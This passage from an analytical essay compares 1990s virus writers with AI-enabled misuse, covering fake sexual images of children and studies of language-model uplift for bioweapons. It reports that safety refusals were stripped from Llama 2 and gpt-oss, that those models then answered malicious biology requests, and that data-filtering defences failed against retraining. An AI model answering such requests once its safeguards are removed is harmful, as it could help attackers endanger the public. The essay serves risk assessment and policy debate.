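Another count comes from the children in the pictures, so it measures the harm more directly. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) describes a British service through which children can report sexual images of themselves. In the first half of 2026, the service received 420 reports of images that the children believed were faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Some of those fakes may have been made with ordinary photo editing. None of these counts identifies the model behind an image, so hosted apps may account for part of the rise.

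In February 2025 the British government's Crime and Policing Bill introduced a new offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying an AI image generator designed for child sexual abuse. The offence goes further than the computer virus laws Gordon asked about, since it covers having the tool as well as using it.

### A better fit for the script-kiddie pattern

The trade in these models resembles the old virus scene more closely than AI-written malware does. On Civitai, 2,804 people had uploaded a "Celebrity" model. Half had uploaded only one, and one user had uploaded 975. They received roughly $1,500 in tips altogether, or about 50 cents each, so hardly any of them can have done it for money. A small group of enthusiasts made the tools, and many more people used them without needing to know how they worked.

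In the formula, c is close to 1 for this offence because almost anyone who wants such a picture can produce it. s is also close to 1, because a faked picture needs only to reach a group chat, whereas a kit virus had to get past other people's scanners. Hawkins and colleagues cite a finding that 15% of American high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school.

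Many teenagers wrote or spread viruses out of curiosity, spite or a wish to show off to friends, and people make fake sexual images for the same reasons. Sexual interest is a further motive, and it is far more common than an interest in assembly language. Most virus writers whom Gordon met disapproved of destructive code. A similar scruple probably restrains few people who make fake sexual images, since someone who makes one for private use can tell himself that nobody will be hurt.

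Websites can block copies of known pictures by using lists of hashes, which work much like antivirus signatures. The Internet Watch Foundation added 317,101 images and videos to its list in 2025. But a picture that someone made of a classmate this morning will not be on any list. Generic detection can help websites spot nudity or signs of AI, though not determine whether the person shown consented to the picture.

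Removing many services at once and warning beginners both worked on booter customers. These measures look more promising because beginners still find these tools through search engines and ordinary websites. The harm to each victim is hard to express in dollars, and deleting the picture from one site does not undo it.

### From virus writers to biological weapons

In 2003 the cosmologist Martin Rees, then Britain's astronomer royal, wrote in Times Higher Education that he expected technology to give millions of people the power to cause events as bad as the worst terrorist attacks. He thought "a fanatic or weirdo with the mindset of those who design computer viruses" could do this without an organised network, and that even one such loner might be too many in a closely connected world.

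Rees suspected that a world in which everybody had a doomsday machine would be too unstable ever to come about. His more immediate fear was that people would realise that nobody could prevent the next attack, and that society would decay under the strain. In a later piece, the University of Bath's *The World in 2050 and Beyond*, he wrote that an atomic bomb requires large special-purpose plants, whereas biotechnology uses small equipment that also has peaceful uses, and that some people already practise it as a hobby.

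The remark about mindset is unfair to most virus writers, who were ordinary young men by Gordon's account. But the argument only requires a population large enough to include a few people like Dark Avenger, who enjoyed destroying data. Its weak point is the claim that millions of people will have the power, because that depends on how hard the work is.

A reviewer in The Independent of the book in which Rees developed the argument called his estimate of the odds "pretty much guesswork", but was not reassured by this, because the dangers carried a very small chance of an enormous loss.

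### Obstacles that virus writers did not face

A virus writer could learn everything he needed from text and try it out at once. Laboratory work also requires tacit knowledge, which comes from practice and is hard to convey in writing. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, written by Jia, Bostock and Mak on behalf of SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, argues that this term lumps together very different skills. The paper estimates that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques within weeks, even without a teacher, but that diagnosing an undocumented kind of experimental failure takes years of experience. It argues that the simplest forms of misuse need only the easier skills. The estimates rest on about 60 years of combined laboratory work, but experienced people can forget how hard something was to learn.

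Materials are a second obstacle. A teenager in 1990 needed only a PC to write a virus, but someone working with living organisms needs premises, equipment and supplies, and some of these come from companies that can ask who is buying. The work also takes a long time, and a model cannot make cells grow faster. Many people who would stay angry long enough to spend an evening with a virus kit would give up long before finishing.

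Dark Avenger's computer viruses could not make him ill, but someone who makes a contagious disease may catch it first, and if it spreads widely it may kill his family. Fear of this probably also deters people who want attention or revenge on a particular enemy. It will not deter people who want to die or who believe the world ought to end. The Independent's reviewer had such people in mind when he mentioned Jonestown and the attacks of 11 September 2001.

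Few people want to kill on a large scale, but some do. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo did, and it had money and trained scientists. Even with these resources, its biological programme failed, and when it released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995 it killed 13 people, far fewer than it had intended. In 2001 somebody posted anthrax to American politicians and journalists, killing five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at a government laboratory, which suggests that professional training does not always keep people from misusing it.

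### The Llama 2 hackathon

*Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment on whether an open-weight model could help with such a plan. At a hackathon at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the researchers asked 17 people to pose as bioterrorists who wanted the 1918 influenza virus. They chose this virus because most people now have some immunity to its descendants, so it would probably not cause another pandemic.

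The participants typed openly malicious requests into two versions of Llama 2, Meta's open-weight model of that year. The standard version nearly always refused, while an uncensored version, which had cost about $200 to make, nearly always tried to answer. After one to three hours, nobody had enough information to obtain the virus, although one person came very close. The Decoder's *Open-source language models could simplify bioterrorism, study finds* overstates this result by saying that several people came very close.

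Critics objected that the experiment had no control group. It compared a model that refused with a model that did not, so it measured the effect of removing the safeguards. Finding out whether the model was any better than a search engine would have required some participants to use only a search engine. Gopal and colleagues themselves wrote that enough information was already available online and in scientific papers.

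The study's follow-up check was also weak. Where participants had missed something, the researchers asked the uncensored model themselves and found that it could answer. But unlike a novice, they knew what to ask and could recognise a false answer. The model invented references and facts, which wasted a good deal of the participants' time.

Gopal and colleagues were mainly warning about later models, which they expected to make fewer such mistakes. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought people were exaggerating the risks of open models and that regulation would hand control of AI to a few companies. A study with seventeen participants and a 2023 model could not settle that dispute, and its result is now out of date.

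### A trial in a real laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, had 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, do the work by hand. They randomly assigned the participants to two groups. The control group could use the internet but no AI. The other group could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the filters against dangerous biology switched off.

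For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on five tasks in 39 four-hour sessions. The tasks represented the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The participants got safety training and a stocked laboratory, but no instructions. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from. The main question was how many people would complete the three core tasks.

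| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| What surveyed experts and forecasters had expected for the core tasks | 27% | 12% |

The difference on the core tasks could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better on the cell-growing task, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. People with AI tended to get further before they stopped, and they were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Heavy users of the models did no better on the cell-growing task than light users.

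So few people finished that the trial could have missed a large effect. The researchers calculated that a trial of this size would have only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of completing the core tasks. When they pooled all five tasks in a later analysis, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6. A tenfold benefit from mid-2025 models is therefore very unlikely, but a doubling is still possible.

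The setting could have biased the result in either direction. The researchers provided the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and participants did not have to combine the separate tasks into one project. But participants also could not study at home or ask anyone for help. Of those with AI, 40% never gave the model a picture of their work, and a determined person might use the tools better.

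The trial also covered only one threat, a beginner attempting laboratory work, as one of its co-authors points out in an account published by METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models. A model might help a trained biologist much more, since an expert can spot bad advice and ask better questions. Trials with experts will be harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success at new research is harder to define.

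### Later evidence and stronger models

People have explained the result in two ways. The hands-on work may have been too hard for the novices, in which case better models may not help much, or the models of 2025 may have given poor advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, reports a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND that at least partly supports the second explanation.

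They looked at one core task in which participants had to choose the right materials before doing any handiwork. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group who requested the right materials, 12 of whom went on to succeed. This suggested that most had failed at the practical work. But many had requested several materials at once, and their notebooks showed that they then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had chosen both the right materials and the right method, so up to 41% of those who started correctly succeeded, compared with 21% on the original count.

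Rodriguez and colleagues traced many of the mistakes to the models and say that models from 2026 no longer make them. But the people who chose correctly may have been more careful or more able. If so, others given the right answer would succeed less than 41% of the time. Still, the reanalysis weakens the idea that a lack of manual skill will protect us indefinitely.

AI was already a large help on tasks that people can do entirely at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices worked on eight sets of biology problems, and those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The gap between this result and that of the laboratory trial is a good reason not to treat test scores as a measure of how well people can do physical laboratory work.

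Forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be only about twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold benefit in the laboratory, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. In the formula's terms, they expected other limits, such as the small number of people who want to cause an outbreak, to restrict the effect of a rise in c. These forecasts are informed opinion about an event with almost no track record.

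The laboratory trial used only hosted models. OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss before publishing it in August 2025, assuming that a skilled attacker with a large budget would retrain it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's staff removed the model's refusals and trained it to be as good at biology as they could make it. The retrained model still did worse than OpenAI's hosted model o3 on all but one of the company's own biology tests, and was about level with o3 on outside tests. It was at most slightly ahead of other open-weight models, which the researchers had not retrained in the same way.

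OpenAI had judged that o3 fell below the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. That judgment was reassuring about gpt-oss, but it does not cover later open-weight models. OpenAI was already treating one of its own models as above that level before gpt-oss came out, and CAISI found GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, a hosted model from December 2025. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models CAISI tested. However, CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, and overall capability is only a rough guide to a model's ability in biology.

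Filtering the training data protects better than refusals do, but partial filtering may achieve little. Wallace and colleagues say that OpenAI roughly halved some biology data for gpt-oss and saw no clear effect on its biology scores. O'Brien and colleagues filtered far more thoroughly. According to The Counterfactual's *The Open-Weight Problem*, their models scored close to random guessing on questions about dangerous biology, and the filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training. But none of the defences they tried withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the missing information in the prompt.

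### Why a quiet record proves little

Amateurs could cause a catastrophe with AI-assisted biology even though they had malware kits for years and caused none, because the damage from malware was easier to repair. Even after NotPetya, which did about $10 billion of damage, companies recovered by restoring or replacing their machines. Deaths are irreversible, and a pandemic can cause millions of them, so L could be hundreds or thousands of times larger.

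Countering a pathogen also takes much longer than fixing a software flaw. Gopal and colleagues note that COVID-19 spread around the world in a few weeks, while developing and distributing countermeasures took more than a year.

A period without a disaster is weak evidence of how likely rare disasters are. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a biological catastrophe would cost $10 trillion and is equally likely every year.

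| Chance per year | Chance of 20 years without one | Average loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | $1 trillion |
| 1% | 82% | $100 billion |
| 0.1% | 98% | $10 billion |
| 0.01% | 99.8% | $1 billion |

Twenty quiet years are fairly good evidence against a yearly chance of 10%, because so long a quiet period would be unusual at that rate. They hardly help distinguish a chance of 0.1% from one of 0.01%, although the average loss differs tenfold. All four rows also assume a constant chance, and the worry about AI is that the chance will rise.

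The number of people who already have the skill gives slightly better evidence. Gopal and colleagues cite an estimate that as many as 30,000 researchers could assemble an influenza virus. If that many people had the ability for 20 years and none deliberately started a pandemic, that makes 600,000 person-years without an attack. By a common statistical rule of thumb, the highest plausible rate is three divided by that number, or one attack per 200,000 person-years. If AI gave 3 million people the same ability, that rate would mean 15 attacks a year.

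The true rate may be far lower, since 15 is the highest figure the record does not rule out. But the researchers also had colleagues and supervisors around them, and careers to lose. People who got the ability from a model would have fewer such restraints, so they may not behave as well as trained scientists have.

One lesson from malware does carry over to biological weapons, because pathogens, like computer worms, copy themselves. Someone who meant only to prove that he could make a dangerous organism, or to harm a few people, might have no more control over its spread than Morris had over the spread of his worm.

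The METR account proposes a laboratory trial about every six months to check new models. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, and four leading models came out while it was running. With a hosted model, a developer can release first and tighten the safeguards if the next trial finds a problem. The account notes that this does not work for a release that nobody can roll back, so for an open-weight model the trial would have to come before publication.
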